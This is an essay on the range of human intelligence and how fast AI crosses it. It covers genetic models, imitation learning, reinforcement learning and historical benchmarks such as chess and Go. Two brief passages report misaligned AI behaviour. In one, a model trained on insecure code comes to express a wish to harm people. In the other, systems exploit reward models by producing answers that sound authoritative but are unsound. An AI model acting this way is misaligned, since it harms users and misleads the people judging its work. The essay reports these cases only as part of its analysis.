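Hsu uses a simple model to estimate how far people are from the limit of what human genes could produce. Suppose that 10,000 variants affect intelligence, that each favorable version adds the same amount, and that a person has an even chance of getting each one. This is the coin model with 10,000 coins. The average person has 5,000 favorable versions, and the standard deviation is

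√(10,000 × ½ × ½) = 50

A genome with all 10,000 is 5,000 above the average, and 5,000 / 50 = 100, so it lies 100 SD above the mean.

The odds against this genome arising by chance are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 1, a number with 3,011 digits. If genes were the only cause of differences in intelligence, the ablest person in a billion, at 6 SD above the mean, would have about 5,300 of the 10,000 favorable versions, only 300 more than the average person.

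But the figure of 100 SD depends on generous assumptions. Hsu thinks the unfavorable versions are mostly the rarer ones, with frequencies of perhaps 10 to 20%. If so, people already have most of the favorable versions, which leaves less room for improvement. If the favorable version of each variant has frequency p, the limit is √(10,000 × (1 − p)/p) SD above the mean. The limit is lower still because the variants have unequal effects and DNA accounts for only part of the variation in scores. The table applies these changes one after another, using a low estimate of DNA's share.

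| Change to the model, keeping the changes above it | Limit above the mean |
| --- | --- |
| None: equal effects, even frequencies | 100 SD |
| Favorable versions have a frequency of 90% | 33 SD |
| Effects vary in size, with many tiny and a few large (an exponential distribution) | 24 SD |
| DNA accounts for only 15% of the variation in scores | 9 SD |

On a normal curve, the ablest person who has ever lived would be a little under 7 SD above the mean, so even the figure in the bottom row would be beyond anyone in history. But the number of variants is also uncertain, because Hsu's estimate of 10,000 came from data on a few thousand people, with more noise than signal. The limit grows with the square root of the number of variants, so if only 1,000 mattered, every figure in the table would be about a third as large. The model makes it plausible that human genes could produce far more ability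 than anyone has had, but we can't tell from it how much more.

Plant and animal breeders have produced changes this large. In an experiment that Hsu describes, breeders selected maize for oil content over more than 100 generations, and the high-oil and low-oil strains now differ by about 32 times the original standard deviation. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, while farm hens lay almost one a day, a rate that perhaps no wild chicken ever reached.

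Intelligence may not respond as oil content did, because the effects of many variants may not add up. Hsu gives two reasons to expect that they roughly do. Relatives resemble each other about in proportion to the DNA they share, as they would if effects added. And if unfavorable variants are uncommon, two particular ones rarely occur together in the same person, so interactions between them contribute little to the differences we see. But the rarity of these combinations also limits what we can learn from the data. No one has ever had a genome with every favorable variant, and the ten-thousandth improvement might do nothing if the others had already fixed the same weaknesses.

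A variant that raises test scores might also harm health or fertility, and a genome that combined thousands of such variants might not produce a viable person. Farm hens bred to lay many eggs often break bones, partly because the eggshells take so much calcium.

A score this far out wouldn't mean much either. A person 100 SD above the mean would have an IQ of 1,600, and there would be nobody with a similar score to compare them with. The model adds up favorable variants, but nobody knows how much better at physics a person with twice as many would be.

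None of these objections makes the rarity of genius a good measure of how hard it is to produce. In the model, a genius is rare because 300 extra coins have to land heads, but a designer who could set each coin would find 5,300 heads no harder to produce than 5,000. The difficulty is knowing which side of each coin is heads. Even for height, which is much easier to measure than intelligence, finding most of the common variants took a study of 5 million people and more than 12,000 variants, according to *The distance between genotype and human intelligence is long*. A team that can't tell the favorable genetic variants from the others is no better off than parents are, and the rarity of genius doesn't show how hard it is to learn which are which.

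### Rocket cars

Grace reaches a similar conclusion without a genetic model. Some people who think the human range is narrow argue that AI should cross it quickly because human brains are so alike. Grace compares them to a car enthusiast with a yard full of rocket cars that look the same, though some reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. The enthusiast is also building a car, which is still slower than any of them. Since the cars in the yard are so similar, the enthusiast expects the homemade car to be going very fast soon after it reaches two miles an hour.

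The mistake is to ignore that a rocket car with a broken fuel tank already contains almost all the design work of a fast one. Repairing it might take an afternoon, whereas turning the first homemade car that can do two miles an hour into a rocket car might take two centuries, even though both cars start at the same speed.

The differences between people could be like those between the rocket cars. If harmful mutations cause much of the variation in intelligence, its spread depends on how often mutations arise, how much harm they do and how strongly selection removes them. People would then vary widely whether better minds were easy or almost impossible to design. As AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* points out, breaking a random piece of a machine often makes it worse, but adding a random piece seldom makes it better. Grace's extreme example is a dead person's brain, which can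 closely resemble a living one. AI surpassed dead people long ago, but that didn't indicate that it would soon surpass living ones.

Grace allows that human variation would be informative in one case, if the harm done by a typical mutation matched the difficulty of designing a small improvement. It's hard to see why the two would match, since a single mutation can disable a gene however long the gene took to evolve.

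One reader objected that computers might quickly become better instances of the same design, and that a single design could allow a wider range of intelligence than the human one. Grace replied that the best AI at any time is by definition the best that anyone has built, and that it would be strange for researchers to have a good design but only broken versions of it. This is a fair reply if researchers get nearly all they can out of each design, but they may not. A training program with an undetected bug can be a broken version of a good design, and whoever finds the bug could get a large improvement in an afternoon.

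The evidence on rare damaging variants counts against the simplest form of Grace's argument, in which a few serious faults separate ordinary people from geniuses. A milder form still works, in which geniuses have the same design as ordinary people but somewhat fewer small flaws. In Hsu's model, when favorable versions have a frequency of 90%, the average person has 1,000 unfavorable versions and a person 6 SD above the mean has about 820.

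This weakens the case for a narrow range, because the small difference between two human brains doesn't show that a builder who had matched one would soon match the other. It weakens the case for an average mind just as much, since a team that reproduced the human design without the flaws could build a mind far above the average, perhaps above everyone. A faithful emulation, however, would copy the person's flaws too. If a team invented its own design, the mind's level would depend on how good that design was, not on how flaws are spread among people.

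### Choosing the best of many

A team that can't make a genius deliberately might still get one by producing many minds, testing them all and keeping the best.

The gain depends on how many minds the team can choose from. For n independent draws from a normal curve, the best lies on average

E(n) = n ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

standard deviations above the mean, where φ is the height of the normal curve and Φ is the share of the curve below z. This comes to 1.5 for the best of 10, 2.5 for the best of 100 and 3.2 for the best of 1,000.

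But the team would pick the highest test score, so we have to correct for luck by multiplying the gain by the test's reliability, as Kelley did. Hsu puts the reliability of good cognitive tests at 0.9 to 0.95, while the short reasoning test in UK Biobank has a reliability of only about 0.6.

| Minds to choose from | Average IQ score of the best | Its expected true score at reliability 0.9 | At reliability 0.6 |
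| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 123 | 121 | 114 |
| 100 | 138 | 134 | 123 |
| 1,000 | 149 | 144 | 129 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of minds adds less than the one before. A team with a poor test would gain more by improving the test than by producing more minds, since the best of 100 chosen by a test with reliability 0.9 beats the best of 1,000 chosen by one with reliability 0.6.

A test can also reliably measure the wrong thing. Van den Berg and colleagues report that the UK Biobank test correlates at about 0.55 with general ability as measured by a full set of tests. The top scorer among 1,000 people would therefore be about 0.55 × 3.2 = 1.8 SD above the mean in general ability, an IQ of about 127.

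### Whom to copy

Emulation makes this kind of selection very attractive, because a team that has scanned one brain can run as many copies as it can afford. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson expected copying to favor "capable people willing to work for low wages". Billions of copies of the first few dozen people scanned might fill almost every kind of job. Hanson later said on The Jim Rutt Show that most emulations would be copies of the few hundred most productive people, out of perhaps ten billion.

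If productivity followed a normal curve, those few hundred people would all be more than about 5.4 SD above the mean. On an IQ scale this would be a score above 180, but productivity isn't IQ. Hsu puts the correlation between test scores and university performance at about 0.4. If the correlation with productivity at work were the same, the few hundred most productive people would have an average IQ in the low 130s. About one person in 70 scores at least that high. In a field such as theoretical physics, where ability probably matters more, the most productive people would presumably score higher.

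Employers might also care more about temperament. One objection to Hanson's forecast, published on Econlib in 2016, is that most emulations would be copies of the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life. Hanson partly anticipated this in his 1994 essay by including willingness to work for low wages. The more employers select for docility or stamina, the less they can select for intelligence, unless the same people also happen to be intelligent.

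The earliest emulations might not be selected for ability. Hanson writes that many could be cryonics patients, people preserved at very low temperatures after death, if legal permission to experiment on their brains were easier to get. He also suggests that early emulations could keep an advantage over later ones because of their greater experience and proven record. In that case, the people who happened to be available at the start might supply a large share of the copies.

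The first emulation might be close to average in intelligence if its donor was a patient who happened to be available. A typical emulation, picked at random from billions of running copies, would be about as able as the people employers found most worth copying.

### How much there is to choose from in training

Choosing the best of many minds helps only to the extent that they differ. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points among people, so the best of 100 people scores about 38 points above the average. If a developer trained the same model 100 times with the same data and program, the results would differ only because of random choices such as the starting values and the order of the examples. There is no reason to expect those differences to be as large as those between people. If the standard deviation were 1 point on a comparable scale, the best of 100 models would score about 2.5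 points above the average.

The best model would also be harder to identify. A test with a standard error of 3 points distinguishes people very well, with a reliability of 0.96. Among models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the same test has a reliability of only 1² / (1² + 3²) = 0.1. The top scorer out of 100 would score about 8 points above the average, but its true score would be less than 1 point above it, so most of the lead a developer announced would be luck. Few developers could afford to train 100 copies of a very large model for so small a gain.

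Choosing among different training methods offers more, since a change of data or design can make a large difference. Developers can also keep the best method, vary it and choose again from the results, as maize breeders did with each new generation until they had plants unlike any in the field they started from. A team choosing among existing people can't do this, so the best it can get by choosing is a scan of the ablest of ten billion.

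## What learning from human work does to a mind's level

The way developers train language models gives a separate reason to expect an average mind, one that doesn't require treating the mind as a random pick from humanity. Developers first teach such a system to predict text, most of which ordinary people wrote. If the system learns to write as they do, it should end up about as able as they are. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a post in the newsletter AGI Friday, describes a more generous version, in which the system could match the smartest of the writers but not surpass them. That argument confused the post's author for a long time.

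But a predictor doesn't learn the average of its writers, and it can outdo any one of them.

### Predicting a crowd of writers

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the system receives the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next word. If it assigned a probability of p to the word the writer actually used, its penalty is −log p. The training program adjusts the system's parameters to reduce the average penalty.

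The penalty is smallest when the probabilities match how often writers continue such a passage in each way. Suppose half the people who write out a certain sum get 12 and the other half get 15. Nobody writes the mean, 13.5, so a system that predicted it would get a heavy penalty every time. The best prediction gives 12 and 15 a probability of one half each.

Earlier words also carry information about who is writing. Suppose experts wrote 10% of the documents on some subject and get a certain question right 95% of the time, while novices wrote the rest and get it right 40% of the time. With no clue about the writer, the best probability for the right answer is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.4, or about 46%. Now suppose the document has already used a technical term that appears in 80% of the experts' documents and 4% of the novices'. The chance that the writer is an expert rises to

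0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.04) = 69%

and the best probability for the right answer rises to 78%. A system that ignored the term would pay a larger average penalty, so training pushes it to estimate the writer's ability. The rarity of experts sets the starting figure of 10%, but a single word can outweigh it.

The data also includes writing by exceptionally intelligent people, though they are rare. If everyone wrote the same amount, people with IQs above 145 would have written over 13 billion words of a ten-trillion-word collection.

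Chess provides a clean test of this because players have ratings. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a small language model to predict the next character in records of 16 million online games, which contained only the moves. Yet a simple classifier using the model's internal activity could distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% when the model's parameters were random.

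Karvonen then altered this internal estimate of skill and had the model play thousands of games against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish. Unaltered, the model won 69.6% of them. Lowering the estimate cut its win rate to 11.9%, while raising it increased the win rate only to 72.3%, perhaps because the average player in the data was already better than the model could be. The gain was much larger in games that began with 20 random moves, where raising the estimate increased the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. The model was able to play better after these openings, but it had probably been predicting weak moves because random openings look like the work of weak players.

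*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) describes a single chess model that takes a player's rating as an input and represents human play at every level from 400 to 2800, so asking for the model's own rating would make little sense.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining produces a model that can simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, a chatbot's level of intelligence depends on which character its developers ask for and how well the model can play it, rather than on how common such people are. But most of their evidence is about personality, not ability. For example, a model that learns to write insecure code may later express a wish to harm people, as if its developers had selected a malicious character.

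Developers can also lower a model's level by accident. In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, the economist Cunningham (2023) points out that models often get extra training on answers written by paid workers who aren't experts. Such a model then predicts what those workers would write, and may make less use of what it learned from specialists.

### How an imitator can beat everyone it imitates

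Suppose 25 advisers answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 60% of the time, with errors that are independent of everyone else's. The majority is right whenever at least 13 of them are:

P = Σ C(25, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4²⁵⁻ᵏ = 0.846, for k from 13 to 25

where C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose k advisers from 25. So the majority is right about 85% of the time, though no adviser does better than 60%. With 101 advisers it would be right about 98% of the time. But these gains depend on the advisers making different mistakes.

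| The advisers' errors | One adviser | Majority of 25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 60% | 85% |
| Identical | 60% | 60% |
| Each is right 80% of the time on easy questions and 40% on misleading ones, in equal numbers | 60% | 58% |

In the bottom row, the majority is almost always right about the easy questions but right only 15% of the time about the misleading ones, so following it is slightly worse than asking one person.

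A language model can take a vote of this kind because it has learned how often writers give each answer. A setting called temperature controls how it uses those frequencies. At a temperature of 1, it gives each answer as often as the writers did, so it would get 60% of the advisers' questions right. Lowering the temperature to τ raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 0.25, a 60% chance of the right answer becomes 0.6⁴ / (0.6⁴ + 0.4⁴), or 84%. Near zero, the model almost always gives the most common answer.

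Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, studied models that outperform everyone whose work they learned from. They proved that this can't happen at a sampling temperature of 1 if each person is equally likely to have produced any given example, because the model's expected score is then the average of the people's scores, which can't be higher than the best of them. A model can outperform them all at low temperatures if the most popular answers are better than the best person's.

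Researchers tested this on chess, using about a billion games from Lichess. They trained separate models on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500. Each model saw only the moves and the result as text, with no board, rules or ratings. It then played 300 games against three levels of the chess engine Stockfish, and forfeited a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

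At a temperature of 0.001, the models that had learned from players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent should win about 95% of the points between them, so the first model was far better than anyone it had learned from. The third model, which had learned from players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players.

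Lowering the temperature helped mainly in a few positions. It raised the first model's chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that they blunder in different ways. For the third model, Zhang and colleagues found that moves in common positions varied less when the data included stronger players. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way. Taking a vote among players can remove random mistakes but can't add understanding that the whole group lacks.

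The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can surpass the best writer it learns from, but weak evidence that imitation leads to genius. Zhang and colleagues say it does not show a model finding solutions no expert could devise. Even the improved models were ordinary players, since most games in Karvonen's sample from the same website were between players rated 1550 and 1900.

An imitator can also surpass its sources in ways other than voting. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, trained language models on paragraphs by simulated experts about fictional people and places. When the experts' errors were independent, a model that learned from 100 experts got over 80% of the facts right, though each expert got only 20% right. The right answer can be the most common one without having a majority if the wrong answers are scattered among many alternatives.

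Voting fails when people share the same misconceptions, but a model can still beat every individual if people write mostly about what they know. In a simulation where each expert had only 1% or 10% of the facts right, a model that learned from enough experts who kept to their own subjects got nearly all the facts right. Cunningham expects a language model to answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about bugs like an entomologist, but also to answer questions about astrology like an astrologer.

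Nobody is a specialist in everything, so a model that matched a typical specialist in each of a hundred fields would beat every person on the total score across all of them, even if it never beat a specialist at that specialist's own subject. Cunningham treats beating the best person on each separate question as a much harder test.

Passing that test requires answers that no contributor had. Abreu and colleagues asked questions that required combining a fact from one expert with a fact from another. Their model got 34% right, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. A crude guessing strategy would get 20%. So models can combine what different people know, but in these experiments they did so much less reliably than they repeated what one person knew.

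### Whether prediction has a ceiling

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that predicting a piece of text can take more intelligence than writing it. A person can easily multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes. Someone reading from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes. Similarly, a scientist writing a paper's results section only has to report what happened in the laboratory, while a predictor has to work out what will happen.

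*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, gives the example of Tycho Brahe. Brahe recorded the positions of the planets for years without discovering the laws of their motion. An AI trained to predict the next entry in his journal would do better if it found those laws, so training would reward it for understanding more than Brahe did.

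Training by prediction keeps rewarding improvement past the human level, but a reward for an ability doesn't guarantee that a system will acquire it. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay noted that people also face tasks they could do better with more intelligence. In studies mentioned on the page about Brahe, language models trained on orbits failed to apply Newton's mechanics. A system can predict well using rules of thumb, and the further gain from finding the real law may be too small for training to lead the system to it.

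### Learning from results

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a score, and changes so that whatever scored well becomes more likely. It can learn without examples of good work, as long as there is a way to recognize success.

In board games, the rules determine who wins, so a program can learn without human examples. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from many human games of Go and then beat the best human players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and became stronger still by playing against itself. Two copies play, the program makes the winner's moves more likely, and the improved copies play again. The opponent improves at the same rate as the learner, so there is always something to learn from, and neither average nor top human play affects the result.

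Most intellectual work lacks the exact rules and clear winner of Go, but some of it comes close. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 partly because programs can check the outcomes of many reasoning tasks. These are language models that write out long chains of working before they answer.

In the usual procedure, the model writes several solutions to the same problem, and a program marks each one 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm compares each mark with the group's average, then makes the right solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If two of eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits DeepSeek-R1 with showing that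 models trained this way can spontaneously start to reflect on their own reasoning.

But if all eight solutions are wrong, every mark equals the average and the model learns nothing. When a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, more than 99% of groups of eight contain no correct solution. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on problems that the model can already solve some of the time after pretraining.

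Researchers dispute how far reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what it learned from human work. They measure this by the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that the standard method often raises success on a single attempt without adding to the problems a model can solve in a large number of attempts, and sometimes reduces them. For example, a model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 80%, the model has become more reliable at a problem it could already solve. The paper proposes adding outside structure through a curriculum, so that the model starts to solve some of the hardest problems and can learn from those successes.

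This limit matters less than it sounds for a mind's place among people. An exam gives a person one attempt at each question, and training took the model in the example from almost certain failure on one attempt to probable success. The limit also depends on what the untrained model could find in many attempts, which isn't the same as what people can find. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that AI systems have begun to do new mathematical work, so they can solve some problems that nobody had solved.

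### When no program can check the answer

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises developers to make a task checkable by a program whenever they can. Such a check is quick and nearly free, and it gives the same score every time. But it is mostly impossible for open-ended helpfulness. *SARL* (2026) calls the dependence on checkable tasks a "bottleneck of verifiability" and says that most of reinforcement learning's recent success has come from tasks with objective answers.

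For other tasks, developers usually train a second model to predict which answers people prefer and use its predictions as the reward. The second model only approximates human judgment, so the system being trained can find answers that the second model overrates. An essay might score highly for sounding authoritative even if its argument is unsound.

Even a reward based on people's judgments doesn't limit a system to the average writer's level, because people can often recognize better work than they can produce. Cunningham cites an experiment in which a model trained on people's judgments of summaries wrote summaries that readers preferred to human-written ones 70% of the time. The comparison may have been unfair, since the human writers may not have been aiming for what the readers were judging. This kind of training can also improve a system only as long as the judges can tell which of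 two answers is better. Ordinary people could help a model write clearer summaries than their own, but they would struggle to tell which of two new theories of gravity was better.

This is another reason to expect the jagged profile, or uneven pattern of abilities, that Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict. A system could go well past the best people in subjects where a program can check its work, but stay closer to the level of its human examples and judges in other subjects.

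### Whether expert data run out

In a 2025 forum debate prompted by Yudkowsky's admission that he had misjudged the distance from the village idiot to Einstein, one participant proposed that language models have spent a long time within the human range because of how developers train them. On this account, models reached roughly human level quickly because the internet supplies an enormous amount of ordinary human writing. Progress then slowed because examples of exceptional thinking are much harder to collect, and reinforcement learning is less general and uses computing power less efficiently. If so, the gap between ordinary and exceptional minds could still be small.

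ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* claims that people are the only possible source of high-quality data for language models. That is too strong for subjects where a program can check answers, because a model's own successful attempts then become new data. The claim is more plausible for work that only an expert can judge.

If the explanation is right, it gives a reason for progress to slow inside the human range, which the case for an average mind was missing. But progress would slow where good examples become scarce, which needn't be near an IQ of 100. In physics, where experts have written many textbooks and papers, that point could be far above average. In a practical skill that people seldom write about, the examples could run out well before a model was as good as an ordinary worker.

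Another participant replied that measurements show no such slowdown. The length of the tasks that models can complete had kept growing at a steady rate, or perhaps slightly faster, after developers stopped relying mainly on more pretraining. Each tenfold increase in computing power had also improved performance by roughly the same amount.

The first participant answered that this was the wrong comparison, because a single training run takes a model from random output to something like human ability in months, while each step beyond that has required new research by people. A third participant thought the two agreed about the growth rate but were judging its suddenness over different periods.

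The figures fit both descriptions. If every tenfold increase in computing power brings the same gain, progress looks steady as long as developers keep multiplying their computing power, even though each step takes ten times as much as the last. The reply is strong evidence against a stall at human level, but it doesn't show that the next step is as easy as the one before. The measurements also don't cover every ability equally well, because tasks that a program can mark are the easiest to put in a test.

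Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that a shortage of data will slow progress but not stop it. Today's methods might need millions of examples of every job, but Forethought expects AI systems that are very good at AI research to invent methods that need no more examples than a person does. The shortage of expert work would then matter much less, since a human physicist becomes an expert after reading only a tiny fraction of what physicists have written. But this depends on AI systems surpassing the best human AI researchers without the new methods, and an experiment in AI research can take weeks to show whether an idea was good.

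## How long machines have taken to cross the human range

Machines have already crossed the human range at several tasks, so we can check whether progress slows within it. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, used examples like these to argue against the idea that an AI at the level of an ordinary person would soon reach Einstein's. Chess programs spent about four decades beating steadily better players before one beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Backgammon programs took about two decades. Machine translation and self-driving cars also seemed to be moving gradually through the human range. Most clear cases of a quick crossing were easy or narrow problems, such as arithmetic.

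On this view, the human range is wide, and a developing machine can spend years inside it. AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, gives other reasons to think so. In most tasks, some people can do almost nothing, so the range starts at the bottom of what is possible. In one year's Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100. A 1957 study of scientists found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the bottom ones.

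These comparisons mix ability with training and effort. Scores are also a crude unit, since an entrant who scored zero may have come close to solving several problems. The time machines have taken to cross the human range is better evidence, because forecasters want an answer in years.

### Five crossings

In 2020 AI Impacts published a series of case studies that date when machines entered and left the human range at particular tasks.

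| Task | Start | End | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the highest human rating, 2006 | about 49 |
| Go | Beginner, 1987 or earlier | Best player, 2017 | over 30 |
| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Level with the best player, 1994 | about 38 |
| StarCraft | Recent learner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | about 20 |
| Image classification | Median of five untrained people, 2012 | Better of two trained people, 2015 | 3 |

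Chess has the best data. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses Elo ratings, which are about 800 for a beginner, 1500 for an average player and 2200 for a professional. The starting date comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it. The end date is 2006, when the program Rybka had a rating of 2902, higher than any person has reached. The study doesn't use Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov as the end date because winning one match doesn't show that the computer was the stronger player overall. Grace's earlier figure of four decades covered only the rise from 1300 to 2800.

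If the programs improved at a constant pace, they gained about 43 points a year. They would have passed the average player around 1973 and then needed another 33 years to pass everyone.

Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, had less data because early Go programs rarely played in tournaments and so had no ratings. The date when programs entered the human range therefore relies on informed guesses, including some by someone who wrote a successful Go program. The end date is firmer. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, and by October a new version was winning 89 of 100 games against the version that beat him.

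AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) dates the start of the crossing to 1956, when Arthur Samuel showed a draughts program on television, though there is little evidence of how well it played. It dates the end to 1994, although the program Chinook never beat the world champion, Marion Tinsley. Chinook drew six games with him that year before he withdrew with pancreatic cancer.

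Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, excluded the video game's built-in opponent, which has information hidden from human players. The starting date for the crossing is an impression from talking to people who write StarCraft programs. Near the end of the crossing, DeepMind's AlphaStar won 5–0 against a professional who seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship series. AlphaStar's rank against humans depends partly on how fast a program is allowed to give commands. Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game Starcraft 2* (2019) reported that it could defeat 99.8% of players, so the crossing wasn't quite complete even a year later.

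The pace of progress also changed during those 20 years. According to the timeline in AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, DeepMind announced its StarCraft project in November 2016. In early November 2018 it still thought the program wasn't ready to play against people, and less than six weeks later the program beat a professional.

The human levels measured in image classification are much closer together than those in other tasks, which helps explain why machines seem to have crossed the range unusually quickly. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) bases its untrained level on five people, researchers and their friends, who had five guesses at what each picture showed and got a median of 81% correct. Its trained level is the score of the better of two people who had practised on a few hundred pictures, which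 was 94.9% correct. Nobody knows how well a talented person could do after years of practice, because people don't compete at this. A chess study with a similar end point would have stopped at the level of a keen amateur. Programs also spent at least 14 years below the untrained level before reaching it.

*AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats the same 5.1% error rate as average human performance, and counts a program as superhuman only when it makes half as many errors, which one did in 2017. So a program from 2015 had either just passed a trained person or just reached the average, depending on how the levels are defined. The same work finds that programs for limit poker took 18 years, from 1997 to 2015, to go from better than average to unbeatable.

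At least one crossing was slow. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* reports that programs for diagnosing this eye disease from images started just below expert level and took around ten years to reach it.

### From single games to general capability

Most of the well-documented cases are board games, and Grace grants that they could all be exceptions. The argument for extending them to general capability is that if a general AI combines many skills, and each skill crosses the human range slowly and at its own time, the combination shouldn't cross much faster.

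Suppose that ten skills each take three years to go from the lowest human level to the highest, and that each starts a year after the one before. If a test gives no credit for being better than the best person and no penalty for being worse than the worst, the average score takes 12 years to cross the human range. If the test counts performance outside the range in full, and every skill improves at the same steady rate throughout, the average takes three years. In both cases, the average takes at least as long to cross the range as a single skill does.

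But chess, Go and poker each had their own programs, and improving one did not improve the others. A language model can improve at law, chemistry and programming in the same training run. The more closely its skills improve together, the closer the 12 years come to three.

Machines might also cross the human range in each skill faster than they did in chess. A commenter on Slate Star Codex pointed out that old chess programs examined every line of play to a certain depth. The number of lines multiplies with each extra move, so the depth increased only steadily while computers got exponentially faster. Grace estimates that programs gained 30 to 60 rating points each time computers doubled in power. If computers doubled in power every two years, their added speed accounted for between 735 and 1,470 of the roughly 2,100 points from beginner to Rybka, and better programming accounted for the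 rest.

Grace guesses that doubling the size of a human brain might be worth 300 points. A program that improved this much per doubling could cover the same distance in seven doublings, or 14 years. As Grace says, the estimate is shaky, because it extrapolates a weak correlation between brain size and intelligence far beyond the range of human brain sizes. Still, it shows that the 49 years may reflect how chess programs worked more than how much people differ.

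### Why the crossings were slow

Scott Alexander, writing on Slate Star Codex, found Grace's record convincing and considered four explanations that might reconcile it with how similar human brains are.

One explanation, Grace's own, is that harmful mutations make people vary widely around a shared design. Alexander thought this left too much out, because it explains why people differ but not why the difference between an average person and Einstein should look large compared with the difference between a mouse and an average person.

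Another possible explanation is that brains evolved for other things and play chess in a very roundabout way. Alexander compares this to a child whose powerful computer is locked so that it runs only Minecraft, and who builds a slow calculator out of Minecraft blocks. Good chess players might be people who can apply more of their brain's power to the game. If so, machines should cross the human range slowly at chess but quickly at tasks that brains evolved for. Image classification seems to fit, though machines crossed that range quickly partly because the end point was low. Driving doesn't fit. It uses the brain's natural skills at recognizing objects and coordinating movement, yet in 2017 Alexander had the impression that self-driving cars had been stuck for a while between the worst human drivers and the best.

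A third possible explanation is that a machine's strengths and weaknesses can average out within the human range. Self-driving cars already had faster reflexes than people and didn't get lost, but they coped badly with ice or with animals running into the road. Alexander accepted that this happens but was surprised that the average would fall within the human range so often.

It is less surprising given that, as one commenter noted, nobody stages a contest between humans and machines unless both have a chance. Scoring also matters. In the example of ten skills, the average stays in the human range four times as long when the test gives no credit for superhuman performance, and most exams stop at full marks. This seems the best of the four explanations for systems with broad abilities, because their skills are so uneven.

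The last explanation, which underlies Alexander's "Zoological IQ", is that the human range really is enormous, just as two kinds of blue whale differ in size by more than a bacterium and an elephant do. Alexander thought this fitted the data very well but found it shocking. It is also hard to test, because mice can't be compared with people at tasks like chess.

### Language models since 2022

Language models allow a more direct check because they attempt a wide range of tasks. A single test can't track their progress for long, because they soon reach its ceiling. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* therefore puts many tests of different difficulty on one scale.

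General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* puts groups of people on that scale by treating each group as another model. The table lists the paper's dates for technical and scientific tests, then dates for other abilities from several works discussed below.

| Ability | People whose level models reached | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical and scientific tests | Crowd workers and other non-specialists | December 2022 |
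| Technical and scientific tests | Highly educated people from other fields | February 2024 |
| Technical and scientific tests | PhD-level specialists | May 2025 |
| Text questions on a range of mental skills | Students aged 13 to 14, around the top fifth | 2023–2024 |
| Graduate-level science questions | PhD-level experts in the subject | about late 2024 |
| Olympiad mathematics | School students who win gold medals | 2025 |
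| Abstract puzzles | Non-specialists | probably by August 2026 |
| Long tasks on a computer | Highly educated people from other fields | about August 2026 |
| Designing machine-learning experiments | The best of at least two experts on each task | 2026 |

The human samples behind the first three rows are small, with only two to four scores for most groups. The average person's scores include the 34.5% that crowd workers got on a large multiple-choice exam, and the educated outsider's score in advanced mathematics comes from one PhD student in computer science. The lab also left out 8 of the 38 tests because they were designed to be easy for people and hard for machines. With those tests included, the average person came out above the specialists, because mostly ordinary people had taken the easy tests.

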